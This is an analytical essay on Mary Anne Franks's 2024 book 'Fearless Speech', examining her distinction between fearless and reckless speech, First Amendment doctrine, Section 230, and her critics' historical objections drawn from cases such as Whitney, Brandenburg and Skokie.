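# Mary Anne Franks's "Fearless Speech" (2024) on Free Speech, Platforms and Harm

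## The book, its author and the law it disputes

*Fearless Speech: Breaking Free from the First Amendment* (2024) is a book about free speech in the United States by Mary Anne Franks, an American law professor. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, in force since 1791, bars government from abridging the freedom of speech, and many Americans regard it as the foundation of their democracy. Franks argues that courts and public opinion have mostly used it to protect "reckless speech", her term for speech that endangers other people. She says it has done little to protect "fearless speech", by which she means criticism of the powerful made at the speaker's own risk.

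### Franks's career and first book

According to Franks's CV (2024), she earned a degree in philosophy and English at Loyola University New Orleans, with a minor in classics. She went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar and completed a doctorate there in modern languages, then earned a law degree at Harvard in 2007. She taught at the University of Miami from 2010 to 2023 before moving to George Washington University, where she holds a chair in intellectual property, technology and civil rights law.

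Much of her influence lies outside the university. She is a founding member of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a nonprofit that fights online abuse, and has been its president since 2018. Franks told the law firm Nixon Peabody in a 2025 interview that the group began with Holly Jacobs, who had struggled to get help after becoming a victim of "nonconsensual pornography", the publication of intimate images without the subject's consent. In 2013 Franks drafted the first model criminal statute on the practice, a text for legislatures to copy or adapt. According to George Washington University Law School's profile *Mary Anne Franks*, it has been the template for multiple state laws. By her count, three states had such laws when the group started, and 49 had them by April 2025.

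Franks spent years drafting laws that punish publishing certain material, and defending them against people who called them censorship, before she turned to the theory of free speech. One recurring opponent was the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the country's best-known civil liberties organisation. In 2015 she published an article titled "The ACLU's Frat House Take on 'Revenge Porn'".

Her first book, *The Cult of the Constitution: Our Deadly Devotion to Guns and Free Speech* (2019), had a wider target, which she called constitutional fundamentalism. By this she meant the habit of reading the Constitution as some believers read scripture, selectively and to one's own advantage. She criticized such readings of the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, as well as the First. The chapter summaries in Stanford University Press's *Table of Contents for The Cult of the Constitution*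 also describe an attachment to the internet, and link it and the attachments to guns and free speech to a growing perception of white men as victims. The book won a PROSE Award from the Association of American Publishers. It was mostly criticism, and Franks has said that she wanted her next book to bring out what is inspiring about speech.

### From article to book

Franks got the idea for the second book from a conversation in about 2018, while she was finishing the first. She was giving a talk at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte and complained to her host, the philosopher Gordon Hull, about what free speech doctrine leaves out. Hull asked whether she knew the ancient Greek concept of *parrhesia*, or frank speech, which the French philosopher Michel Foucault had lectured on at Berkeley in 1983.

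Franks followed with an article in the *First Amendment Law Review* in 2019, also titled *Fearless Speech*, and thanked Hull in its opening note. She proposed a sliding scale on which government and private bodies would give speech more protection and encouragement the more fearless it was, and less the more reckless it was. The proposal concerned constitutional law as well as manners, since she wanted sincere, critical and brave speech to be the standard for First Amendment protection.

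Over the next five years she published on most of the book's subjects, including deepfakes (with Ari Waldman, in 2019), the internet as a "speech machine" (with Danielle Citron, in 2020) and the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in a stalking case. A Knight Foundation grant supported the research. Bold Type Books published the book on 15 October 2024. Collins, in *Mary Anne Franks targets 'antidemocratic, racist, misogynistic, and corporate self-interest speech'*, describes the publisher as a partnership between a journalism nonprofit and the Hachette Book Group.

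An earlier CV for Franks on the George Washington University Law School site lists the book with a milder subtitle, "Free Expression and the Promise of American Democracy". Although the final subtitle, "Breaking Free from the First Amendment", sounds like a call for repeal, Franks explained it differently on a podcast from the UC National Center for Free Speech and Civic Engagement (2024). She said that most conversations have nothing to do with constitutional law, and that people should feel free to ask what makes speech good without first asking whether it is legal. She also distinguished what the law must protect, because government is dangerous, from what private people should choose to promote, which the article had treated as one matter. She still wants to change the law, and said in the same interview that courts should weigh the costs and benefits of speech in every case, which would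 be a large change.

The book has two parts. Library Journal's review notes that the book opens with *The Birth of a Nation*, the 1915 film that glorified the Ku Klux Klan. The four chapters of the first part share an image of fire. Franks took it from the *Memphis Free Speech*, the Black journalist Ida B. Wells's newspaper, which a white mob burned after Wells wrote against lynching.

- "Burning Crosses" deals with racist and antisemitic speech and with the ACLU's defence of the people who engage in it.
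- "Burning Women" covers pornography, stalking, and the defamation suit that the actor Johnny Depp won against his former wife Amber Heard.
- "Burning Books" sets state restrictions on schools and libraries against the complaint about "cancel culture".
- "Burning Down the Public Square" is about the technology industry.

In the second part, Franks explains the Greek idea of fearless speech, *parrhesia*, in a chapter called "The Promise of Fearless Speech" and tells the stories of people who in her view lived up to it. In "Fostering Fearless Speech" she makes proposals for education, law schools and technology companies. The conclusion takes its title, "I Choose My Own Way to Burn", from a play about Sophie Scholl, the student whom the Nazis executed in 1943 for distributing pamphlets against them. In a review also titled *Fearless Speech*, the French legal scholar Pauline Trouillard (2025)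 admires the diagnosis in the first part but finds the second part weaker. She objects that Franks offers the portraits without any real legal analysis and never spells out what *parrhesia* would mean for the law.

### The law in dispute

The First Amendment begins with the words "Congress shall make no law", and it restrains only government. Lawyers call the conduct it restrains "state action", where "state" means government at any level, including the police, public schools and public universities. A private company that deletes a post does not violate the amendment, and neither does a woman who blocks a man for harassing her online, an example Franks uses. The George Washington Law Review's *Volume 94 Symposium* (2025) summarises a debate in which she went further and argued that a private body that declines to carry a speaker is exercising its own First Amendment right to choose the speech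 it associates with.

The First Amendment restricts only government action, but in a Freedom Forum Institute survey that Franks cites, 65 per cent of respondents thought that social media companies violate users' First Amendment rights by banning them over the content of their posts. The argument of "Burning Books" also depends on the distinction between state and private action. Florida's 2022 law against teaching that might cause students guilt or distress on account of their race or sex was state action, whereas a boycott of an author, however harsh, is not.

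For almost 150 years, judges took the word "Congress" literally and did not apply the First Amendment to the states either. The Supreme Court settled only in the 1920s and 1930s that the Fourteenth Amendment, adopted in 1868 to restrain the states after the Civil War, requires them to respect freedom of speech too, a step lawyers call incorporation. Before then, a state could jail someone for an abolitionist speech without breaching the First Amendment as courts understood it. States and towns do most of the policing in the United States, so the amendment did not cover a great deal of censorship. Franks relies heavily on this gap. Her critics do not deny it, but they draw different conclusions from it.

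Where the amendment does apply, courts normally use "strict scrutiny" to judge laws that single out speech for its content. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and few laws survive this test. The Supreme Court held in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) that the test applies even when the government had good intentions. However, a judicial opinion excerpted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) complains that some lower courts still uphold laws that discriminate between types of speech, on the theory that the laws are aimed at side effects of the speech and not at its message.

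The main exceptions are the unprotected categories, kinds of speech that government may punish for their content:

| Category | What it covers, roughly |
| --- | --- |
| Incitement | Speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action |
| True threats | Serious expressions of an intent to commit violence |
| Fighting words | Face-to-face insults likely to provoke a violent reaction |
| Defamation | False statements of fact that damage someone's reputation |
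| Obscenity | Patently offensive sexual material that appeals to prurient interest and lacks serious value |
| Child pornography | Sexual images of real children |

Franks approves of at least one of these exceptions. In *Mary Anne Franks wrongly criticizes First Amendment as irrelevant to courageous speech*, the political scientist John R. Vile (2025) reports that she praises *New York v. Ferber*, the 1982 decision on child pornography, for letting government regulate speech whose harms outweigh its benefits. She complains that the Court reasons from harm when it wants to and at other times denies ever having done so.

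Hate speech is not on the list. Trouillard thinks this may be the strangest feature of American law to Europeans, and reads Franks's book partly as an explanation of why it is missing. An American prosecutor can charge a racist speaker for a true threat or incitement, but not for the racism itself.

The rule against viewpoint discrimination is stricter than the rule on content. A court might uphold a ban on all political posters in buses, which depends on content, but would almost certainly strike down a ban on posters that criticise the mayor, which depends on viewpoint. The rule applies even within the unprotected categories of speech, for which TalksOnLaw's *Defending Words* cites *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992). The city had prosecuted a teenager for burning a cross on a Black family's lawn, under an ordinance against symbols that arouse anger on the basis of race, religion or gender.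 The state's highest court had read the ordinance as covering only fighting words, which the city was free to ban. The Supreme Court still struck it down, because the city had banned only the fighting words that expressed ideas it disfavoured. Any proposal to give fearless speech more legal protection than reckless speech has to overcome this rule, and one of Franks's critics, the lawyer Robert Corn-Revere, contends in *Fearless Speech Ignores History to Make a Point* (2025) that her proposals are rooted in viewpoint discrimination.

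Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is a statute, which Congress passed in 1996 and could amend or repeal by an ordinary vote. One provision stops people from suing an online service over most of what its users post. Another protects the service when it takes material down. Neither covers what a company writes itself, and the statute does not affect federal criminal law. Franks accepts the protection for removals, which she considers consistent with the companies' First Amendment rights, but objects to how broadly courts have read the protection for hosting. If Congress repealed Section 230, the First Amendment would still limit what anyone could sue over. A website might then have to pay defamation damages for a false accusation it hosted, but an opinion, however hateful, would generally remain protected.

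### Public reception

The book drew attention well beyond law schools. Lee Bollinger, a former president of Columbia University, endorsed it, as did the legal scholar Martha Minow and Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of the law school at Berkeley. Kirkus Reviews called the case compelling but warned that the zealous tone might put off some readers and that Franks "leaves it for others to make the counterargument". Others soon made it, in print and at public events. In October 2024 she appeared at the National Constitution Center's *2024 National First Amendment Summit* with Keith Whittington, a scholar of campus speech, and Alex Morey of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a civil liberties group. Later that month The Volokh Conspiracy published *"Fearless Speech" Doesn't Take First Amendment History Seriously*, a critical review by Jacob Mchangama, a historian of free speech,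 along with her response and his reply. Collins, in *Let the uninhibited debate begin!*, reported that she was willing to debate Greg Lukianoff, FIRE's chief executive. Corn-Revere, FIRE's chief counsel, debated her instead at an event Brooklyn Law School hosted in April 2025, and the Cato Institute's *Cato Free Speech Debate* paired the two again. Her opponent at the George Washington symposium in 2025 was a faculty colleague, Jonathan Turley, who has written a rival book on free speech. Mchangama is also a senior fellow at FIRE, so much of the organised criticism comes from people with ties to that one group, although Vile and Turley are critics with university posts.

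## What separates fearless speech from reckless speech

The ancient Athenians had two words often translated as "free speech". *Isegoria* was the equal right of citizens to take part in debate in the democratic assembly. *Parrhesia* was the licence to say what one pleased to whomever one pleased, usually with a critical edge. A citizen who flattered a general in the assembly was exercising isegoria, but this would not normally have been called parrhesia. Franks takes the contrast from the political theorist Teresa Bejan and the legal scholar Keith Werhan, and builds her ideal on parrhesia. That may create a difficulty for her, since a law that treats all speakers equally is much easier to write than one that favours brave speakers.

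### What Franks takes from Foucault

In his 1983 Berkeley lectures, Foucault described parrhesia by the speaker's relation to truth, danger, criticism and moral duty. Franks thinks American free speech could benefit from three features of parrhesia: sincerity, criticism and courage.

Foucault contrasted frankness with rhetoric, the skill of persuading an audience whatever the speaker believes. Franks prefers the word "sincerity", by which she means that speakers say what they really think and take responsibility for it. This rules out the devil's advocate and anyone playing a part.

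Fearless speech has to criticise someone more powerful than the speaker. A philosopher who criticises a tyrant may be using parrhesia, and so may a pupil who criticises a teacher, but a father who scolds his child is not. A king generally cannot use it, because he risks nothing. Franks allows that criticising someone weaker may be justified or even necessary, but it can never be fearless speech in her sense.

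Franks considers courage the most important feature. The speaker must be the one in danger, and the danger must come from someone with the power to do harm. The speaker need not risk death, and Foucault also counted losing the freedom to speak. His example from Greek drama is Creusa in Euripides' *Ion*, who publicly accuses the god Apollo of raping her when she was a girl. Apollo is far more powerful than she is and may retaliate.

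Franks leaves truth and duty off her list but brings them back when she applies it. In the article she adds that parrhesia implies some competence and knowledge, and cites Foucault on a pejorative sense of the word, which Plato used for citizens who say anything, however stupid or dangerous for the city. On the UC National Center for Free Speech and Civic Engagement podcast, she said that fearless speech serves truth, equality and justice. These additions matter because a bigot can be sincere, critical of the government and brave.

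### Recklessness, harm and offence

Franks takes the term "reckless" from criminal law. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted as a model for state legislatures, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of harm. A reckless speaker knows that their words may well get somebody hurt and speaks anyway, without a good enough reason to take that risk. On the podcast, she described recklessness more loosely as caring more about a benefit to oneself than about possible harm to others.

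The distinction depends heavily on the word "unjustifiable". Speech against a dictatorship can endanger the speaker's family and friends, but most people think the cause justifies the risk, so few would call it reckless. Someone has to decide which causes justify such risks, and if a government official does, the decision comes close to a judgment on the speaker's opinions.

The word "consciously" causes a different problem. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court sided with a man who had sent a singer more than 1,000 unwanted messages. The Court required proof that he had consciously disregarded the risk that she would find them threatening. Trouillard reports Franks's objection that the legal system protects such men by presenting them as unaware of what they are doing. Yet conscious disregard is part of her own definition, and a deluded stalker with no idea that he is frightening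 anyone would not meet it. Her main example of reckless speech fits poorly for the opposite reason. At the Brooklyn Law School event, she said that the neo-Nazis who planned to march through Skokie, Illinois, in the 1970s wanted to terrorise the Holocaust survivors there. Criminal lawyers would call that purpose, which is worse than recklessness. I think the fairest reading is that Franks cares more about the harm than about the speaker's exact state of mind.

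Franks does not count offence as harm. The Supreme Court held in *Cohen v. California* (1971) that California could not punish Robert Cohen for wearing a jacket with the words "Fuck the Draft" in a courthouse, however offensive others found it. The Illinois Supreme Court relied on *Cohen* when it ruled that the Skokie marchers could display swastikas, reasoning that officials have no principled way to tell one offensive emblem from another. Franks thinks *Cohen* was right and the Illinois court misapplied it. The jacket was crude, but it was political and threatened nobody. About half of Skokie's population was Jewish, and according to expert testimony she quotes, survivors would have taken the marchers' regalia to mean that the Nazis knew where they were and would come for them.

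Similarly, Franks writes that calling Jews an inferior people may be merely offensive, but saying that they should be exterminated is dangerous. She concedes that censoring beliefs in racial or religious superiority would be open to abuse and probably counterproductive, so her category of reckless speech leaves out much racist speech. However, she also counts advocating discrimination by race, religion or gender as reckless, and here the line is much less clear. Someone who argues that women should not serve in combat units is advocating discrimination by gender, but this is also an ordinary political opinion.

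### Evidence that speech leads to violence

To support her claim that hateful speech physically endangers people, Franks relies on *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, a 2018 working paper by Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz of the University of Warwick. They examined more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany over two years, along with data on the communities where the attacks happened, including wealth, demographics, newspaper sales, number of refugees and Facebook use. Franks reports that attacks were about 50 per cent more frequent where Facebook use per person was one standard deviation above the national average. If use followed a bell curve, roughly one community in six would be at or above that level. Franks took the 50 per cent figure from an August 2018 *New York Times* article, not from the paper itself.

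Comparing communities cannot by itself show that Facebook caused attacks, because places where people use it heavily may differ in other ways. Müller and Schwarz based their causal claim on "quasi-random shifts" in exposure to anti-refugee sentiment, meaning changes that were close to random. They wrote that more exposure can increase the number of attacks, but that social media does not cause such crimes "out of thin air".

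The finding supports the view that hateful speech can raise the risk of violence, but it is weaker evidence that a particular speaker was reckless. As Franks describes it, the paper studies how hostile sentiment spreads through a network, while a prosecutor would have to show that one author disregarded a substantial risk from their own words. The finding therefore seems more useful to a company deciding what to circulate than to a court in a criminal case.

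### Four speakers

Sophie Scholl is Franks's model of a fearless speaker. In February 1943 a janitor saw her throw leaflets from a balcony at the University of Munich and reported her to the Gestapo. Her interrogators offered to spare her life if she implicated her brother and pledged allegiance to Hitler, but she refused. At the trial, where the defendants had no right to speak, she interrupted the judge to say that somebody had to make a start.

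Scholl came from a middle-class family and had belonged to the girls' branch of the Hitler Youth, so she could have stayed safe by keeping quiet. In Franks's scheme, a fearless speaker does not have to belong to an oppressed group, as long as she is weaker than those she criticises. Even Scholl does not fit the ideal perfectly, because Foucault's speaker says openly "I am the one who thinks this", while her resistance group, the White Rose, mostly worked anonymously and at night. She spoke openly only after her arrest. The ideal should surely include her leaflets, which would mean that a speaker can be sincere without signing her name.

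Christine Blasey Ford is a harder case because the facts are in dispute. In September 2018 she testified to the Senate that Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh had sexually assaulted her in 1982, when she was 15 and he was 17. Kavanaugh denied it. After Ford went public, people posted her private information online, hacked her email and sent death threats that forced her family out of their home. Franks compares her to Creusa and finds all three features in her testimony, but calls it parrhesia only "if Ford was telling the truth".

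That condition requires more than sincerity, since a witness can honestly identify the wrong man. It also means nobody could have classified the testimony with certainty on the day she gave it, though everyone could see the risk she was taking. A listener can sensibly treat such a risk as a reason to take the speaker seriously, and Foucault himself thought courage was a kind of proof of sincerity. But a judge who had to give true accusations more protection than false ones would need to settle the facts first.

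Risk is not a reliable sign of sincerity either, because some people seek it out. Franks writes that the right-wing provocateur Milo Yiannopoulos and others like him say outrageous things to provoke a backlash, which they then offer as evidence of their courage. She excludes them from fearless speech based on their sincerity and access to power. Werhan, whom she quotes, suggests also checking whether the speaker is flattering his own audience. A speaker who tells his followers what they want to hear is not confronting anyone with the truth, even if other people hate him for it.

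Franks doesn't count Alex Jones, the radio host who claimed that the Sandy Hook school shooting never took place, as a fearless speaker because, she says, he admits to performing. The article she cites is about his lawyer's statement that Jones was "playing a character". That is weak evidence of what Jones believes, and it would be strange if his status depended on his beliefs. Even if he believed every word, the bereaved parents he accused of faking their children's deaths would be no better off. The harm to them is a much better reason to exclude him, and defamation law already covers it.

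### When speech is both

The next case is hypothetical and not from Franks. An unemployed man with no following becomes convinced that his government is secretly settling a religious minority in his town. He writes leaflets that accuse the responsible minister of treason and call on his neighbours to drive the newcomers out. He signs the leaflets and means what he writes. He continues even though the police have warned him that he may go to prison. He also knows that somebody may attack a family because of what he writes.

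This man sincerely criticises people far more powerful than he is, at his own risk. He is also reckless by the Model Penal Code's definition. Speech can therefore be both fearless and reckless, and a sliding scale that raises protection for fearlessness and lowers it for recklessness can't be applied to such speech until someone decides which counts for more.

Franks could respond by dividing the leaflet, protecting the attack on the minister but not the call to drive people out. She could deny that the man is fearless, on the grounds that he lacks knowledge or does not serve justice. Or she could say that he is not powerless relative to his targets, since he belongs to the majority and they do not. She reasons this way about the Skokie marchers, who in her view were using the privileges of their race and gender, and she complains that the ACLU confuses being disliked with being vulnerable.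 On the podcast she said that when protecting a vulnerable person slightly burdens somebody else, one should err on the side of the person with less power. Her slogan for this is "the last girl", and she said that if the last girl can speak, everybody can. Anti-trafficking advocates adapted the phrase from Gandhi's advice to judge a plan by its effect on the weakest person one knows.

Dividing the leaflet seems to me the best of these answers, because it does not require a ruling on the man's motives or social rank. But it makes his courage irrelevant, since a coward who wrote the same words under a false name would get the same treatment.

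When the law professor Sarah Haan discussed the book at Brooklyn, she offered a simpler reading, in which reckless speech supports existing hierarchies of power and fearless speech challenges them. This gives different results from a test of harm. A columnist who praises a governor supports the powerful without endangering anybody, so the column would be neither fearless nor reckless under Franks's definitions. An activist who publishes a judge's home address may be challenging power, but is reckless by Franks's definition if the judge's children live there.

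Haan has grounds for drawing the connection with power. Franks often describes hateful speech as an attempt to preserve white male supremacy, and the publisher's description, which Collins reproduces, uses "reckless speech" to mean the promotion of misogyny, racism, religious zealotry and corporate self-interest. The choice between the two readings has legal consequences. Government can often act against a risk of injury without taking sides in an argument, but it has to take sides to punish speech for supporting a hierarchy.

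### A legal rule or an ideal

Franks's practical suggestions in the 2019 article were milder than its sliding scale. She wrote that government's main duty was to leave fearless speech alone, and that protests against the police, prisons and university administrations should get as much "breathing room" as public welfare allows. Private bodies were to encourage fearless speech. She also suggested that courts, lobbyists, the media and civil liberties groups use fearlessness to decide where to direct their attention. A group like the ACLU could do this without any change in the law.

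On the podcast, she used neo-Nazis to illustrate the distinction she later drew between protecting and promoting speech. Not jailing them for what they say protects their speech, but it does not oblige a business to carry their words or a teacher to spend class time on them. According to The George Washington Law Review's summary of the 2025 symposium, she said that any government action to fix the culture of free speech would violate the First Amendment.

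Franks has sometimes blurred the difference between protecting speech and promoting it. At Brooklyn she asked what it is "other than promotion" for a city to shut down and assign its police to guard a neo-Nazi march. But a right to march is not worth much if a crowd can stop the marchers by force. Franks's own article describes how the mayor of Philadelphia refused to protect a women's antislavery convention in 1838, and a mob burned down the hall. She rightly presents this as an outrage, and it suggests that police protection is part of what government owes speakers. Corn-Revere replied at Brooklyn that the book wrongly assumes that "to protect speech is to endorse it", and I think he is right on this point.

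In the abstract of his review essay, Corn-Revere adds that the contrast between fearless and reckless speech offers "no coherent theory" of what the First Amendment should protect. His charge of viewpoint discrimination is strong against the 2019 sliding scale, because a court that gave criticism of a governor more protection than praise would be favouring one viewpoint. Franks's modern examples make the worry more concrete, since they include Black Lives Matter protesters, the student survivors of the Parkland school shooting and people who demonstrated against Trump and Kavanaugh, but no one who took similar risks for a conservative cause. The charge is much weaker against advice to private people, who are free to prefer some opinions to others. It is also weaker against a rule about harm, if the rule applies to everyone who threatens or endangers others.

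Franks answers the charge of incoherence most clearly when she argues that the courts are the inconsistent ones. On the podcast, she defended this argument with the exception for child pornography that *Ferber* established. Some people explain the exception by saying that the images record the abuse of a child. Franks points out that children sometimes photograph themselves and someone else then distributes the picture. Most people agree that the law may ban such a picture, even though no one abused the child to make it. She concludes that the image itself causes the harm, and takes this as support for weighing harms against benefits in every case.

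The example shows that harm can justify an exception, but not that judges should do the weighing case by case. Once a court has defined a category such as child pornography, people can find out in advance what the law forbids, but they have to guess if judges weigh each case afresh. Franks would probably answer that this worry about a chilling effect is overdone. In the article she quotes the legal scholar Leslie Kendrick, who calls the Supreme Court's case for it "unpersuasive empirical guesswork". Kendrick may be right that the Court's evidence is weak, but uncertain rules could still deter some people.

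Another problem is who does the weighing. In *Whitney v. California* (1927), the Supreme Court used the "bad tendency" test to uphold the conviction of Anita Whitney, a communist. The test let states punish speech that tended to incite crime or disturb public order, and Corn-Revere accuses Franks of reviving that reasoning. Franks believes the Court was wrong about Whitney, and Mark Storslee, who moderated the 2025 symposium, asked how her own approach would have handled the case. According to the law review's summary, she replied that race, gender and class predict the Court's decisions better than the text of the Constitution does. Even if that is true, it would not help a judge who had to rule on Whitney's appeal. Franks could say that Whitney challenged the powerful and endangered no vulnerable group, but a prosecutor in 1927 would have said that a revolution endangers everybody.

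Trouillard, who is much more sympathetic, suggests a legal use for parrhesia that Franks does not spell out. Legislatures could act against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which rich or powerful people bring to silence their critics. This fits fearless speech well, because such lawsuits are one of the most common ways to punish a weaker critic. A judge can also dismiss a baseless claim without deciding whether the defendant is brave or has the right politics. The European Union adopted a directive on these lawsuits in April 2024. It covers only civil and commercial cases with a cross-border element, and Trouillard notes that France would have to go further to deal with defamation, which is a crime there.

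## Whether the First Amendment has mainly protected the powerful

Franks wants to change free speech law partly because of her reading of its history. In a passage that Mchangama quotes, she argues that the rhetoric of free speech has maintained "a neo-Confederate ideology of white male supremacy". Vile quotes a milder claim of hers, that the First Amendment has had "little to no relevance" for the bravest speech in the country's history. The two claims need different evidence, because a law can fail to help brave speakers without helping their enemies.

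### From Wells to Skokie

Ida B. Wells is one of Franks's main examples of a speaker whom the First Amendment did not protect. In 1892 Wells wrote in the *Memphis Free Speech* that the usual excuse for lynching, the rape of white women by Black men, was a lie. Franks told the audience at Brooklyn Law School that the suggestion of consensual relationships between the races enraged white men. Wells was out of town when a mob destroyed her newspaper. The First Amendment gave her no claim against the mob, whose members were private citizens, or against Tennessee, because it did not yet bind the states.

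The First Amendment did not then apply to the states, so it gave abolitionists in the South no protection from state laws. Even where it did apply, it often failed to protect speakers. In 1798, seven years after ratification, Congress made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government. In 1917, police in Washington arrested suffragists who picketed the White House, and an appeals court later threw out their convictions because of defects in the charges, not on free speech grounds. Franks is right that abolition and women's suffrage owed very little to First Amendment law.

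Vile objects that most of the abuses Franks describes were already illegal, and that blaming the First Amendment for them is like blaming homicide laws for murder. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames the amendment for what happened to Wells. But the amendment was still of little use to her, because nobody could enforce it in Memphis.

Franks then contrasts two criminal cases. Charlotte Anita Whitney came from a wealthy Oakland family and, according to a Middle Tennessee State University encyclopedia entry, joined suffragist groups and the Socialist Party before helping to found a communist one. California charged her under its Criminal Syndicalism Act of 1919, which punished advocating crime or violence to bring about political change, or organising a group that did so. She faced five counts and the jury convicted her on one, according to Justice Sanford's 1927 opinion for the Supreme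 Court. On the UC National Center for Free Speech and Civic Engagement podcast, Franks described Whitney as a feminist labour organiser who spoke out against racism and lynching. That description is accurate, but the Court upheld her conviction for her part in the Communist Labor Party, not for anything she had said about lynching.

Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, invited a television crew to a rally in 1964 and said on film that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a law much like California's. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the state had punished mere advocacy. It overruled *Whitney* and set the present test for incitement, which covers only speech that is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. Franks does not think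 it a coincidence that the Court changed its mind for a Klansman after upholding the conviction of a left-wing woman.

The litigation over Skokie then made neo-Nazis the symbol of American free speech, though people often misdescribe what the courts decided. In June 1977 the US Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, only that Illinois had to give the Nazis a prompt appeal or suspend the order against them. Brooklyn Law School's account wrongly says the justices upheld a permit to march. The Illinois Supreme Court allowed the swastikas in January 1978. That May, a federal appeals court struck down the town's ordinances, including one that required $350,000 of insurance before a march.

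The Nazis rallied in a Chicago park and never marched in Skokie. Aryeh Neier, who ran the ACLU at the time, concluded that it is best to take hate speech "in stride" and answer it peacefully. In *Witch Hunts*, Franks (2019) replied that fear of violent counter-demonstrators may have done as much to keep the Nazis away. She compared Skokie with Charlottesville, Virginia, where the ACLU won white supremacists the right to rally in a downtown park in 2017. One of them drove into a crowd, killing Heather Heyer and injuring 35 other people.

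### The cases her critics cite

Franks said on the podcast that even after the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to the states, draft resisters, communists and labour activists lost, "every one of them", and that this began to change only in the 1960s. That is wrong, because the Court ruled for a radical union organiser in a companion case to *Whitney* on the same day, and other such rulings followed. Mchangama accuses her of skipping the civil rights cases between *Whitney* and *Brandenburg*. Corn-Revere also cited *Stromberg* and *Near* at Brooklyn.

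| Case | Speaker | What the Supreme Court decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Fiske v. Kansas* (1927) | An organiser for a radical union | Reversed his conviction, because Kansas had no evidence that the union advocated crime or violence |
| *Stromberg v. California* (1931) | A young communist who led children in saluting a red flag | Reversed her conviction, because a ban on flags that symbolised opposition to organised government was too vague |
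| *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) | The publisher of an antisemitic newspaper | Barred the state from shutting down the paper in advance, with narrow exceptions for other cases |
| *Herndon v. Lowry* (1937) | A Black communist organiser sentenced to at least 18 years | Reversed his conviction, because Georgia's insurrection law was too vague as the state's courts read it |
| *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) | A civil rights organisation | Protected its membership lists from the state, on the ground of freedom of association |
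| *Garner v. Louisiana* (1961) | Black students at whites-only lunch counters | Reversed their convictions for lack of evidence that they had disturbed the peace |
| *Edwards v. South Carolina* (1963) | 187 Black students who marched at the State House | Held that convicting them violated their freedoms of speech, assembly and petition |
| *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) | A newspaper and civil rights supporters who advertised in it | Required public officials who sue for defamation to prove a knowing or reckless falsehood |

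Some cases help the critics more than others. The majority in *Garner* did not decide whether the sit-ins were protected speech. Corn-Revere used *Near* to show that "disenfranchised groups" were the first to benefit, which is an odd choice because Jay Near's paper blamed crime in Minneapolis on Jewish gangsters. But *Herndon*, *Edwards* and *Sullivan* are serious omissions from a history of whose speech the Court protected.

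They also weaken Franks's suspicion about *Brandenburg*. The justices supported their ruling by citing *Herndon* and *Bond v. Floyd* (1966). In *Bond*, the Court had ruled for a Black legislator whom Georgia's House of Representatives refused to seat because he opposed the Vietnam War. So the Klan leader benefited from rules the Court had already applied to Black speakers. One of the lawyers on his brief was Eleanor Holmes Norton, a Black civil rights activist who later represented the District of Columbia in Congress.

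Civil rights speakers also benefited from *Brandenburg*. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants. Charles Evers of the NAACP warned at a meeting that anyone caught in "racist stores" would have their neck broken. The merchants sued, and the state's courts held the NAACP, Evers and others liable for about $1.25 million. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment without dissent in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). Justice John Paul Stevens applied the *Brandenburg* test and found Evers's speeches protected because no violence had followed directly from them.

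Mchangama also faults Franks for leaving out Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and called free speech "the dread of tyrants". Douglass could never have spoken in the South, but in the North he won over audiences, and the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison wrote that he had never hated slavery so intensely as when he first heard Douglass speak. Northern mobs also broke up abolitionist meetings, however. Douglass's example is good evidence that oppressed people valued free speech as a principle, but it is not evidence about First Amendment law, which did not then bind the states.

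On the UC National Center for Free Speech and Civic Engagement podcast, Franks denied claiming that the amendment plays no role and accepted that it had sometimes served equality, mentioning *Cohen* and some of the civil rights cases. She said her book is a corrective for readers who have already heard the flattering version, and that its heroes are "the free speakers, not the law and not lawyers". The students in *Edwards* fit this description well, because they marched in 1961, two years before the Court vindicated them. However, her answer concedes much of what her argument depends on. If the law eventually helped, a book about its failures should explain when and why.

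For her 2019 article, Franks searched a legal database and found 515 Supreme Court cases on freedom of expression. Women had brought 59 of them and litigated 38. These figures show how few women took part, but not who gained, since they count Herndon and Brandenburg alike as men. Better evidence for her view is the law professor John Coates's finding, which she cites in *Witch Hunts*, that almost half of First Amendment challenges now benefit businesses and trade groups.

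In that article she also grants that the ACLU's early work largely served dissidents and campaigners for equality, and says that free speech law has since moved towards protecting the powerful. This account fits the record much better than the claim that the amendment has served white male supremacy throughout. She also thereby concedes most of her critics' points about the mid-twentieth century.

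### Nazis today, Jews tomorrow

Civil libertarians' standard reason for defending people they despise is that if the government can censor Nazis today, it will censor Jews tomorrow. Franks calls this the bad precedent theory and rejects each of its premises.

The theory assumes that vulnerable groups have a freedom that a bad precedent would take away. Franks replies that governments and mobs have always silenced these groups without waiting for a precedent. Mobs certainly don't need one, but prosecutors do need a valid law. Between 1917 and 1920, 20 states adopted criminal syndicalism laws like the one used to convict Whitney. When the Court struck down Ohio's law in a Klansman's case, it also prevented other states from using such laws against people like Whitney, which is the kind of benefit the theory predicts.

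Franks also thinks the theory compares the wrong things. For her, the issue is whether anyone, Nazi or not, may terrorise people or call for their extermination, and a ban on doing so would take nothing from Jews. Courts can sometimes draw this line. In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a state may ban cross burning done with intent to intimidate, although Trouillard writes that the Court extended *Brandenburg* to protect cross burning. The justices objected only to a provision that let jurors infer the intent from the burning itself.

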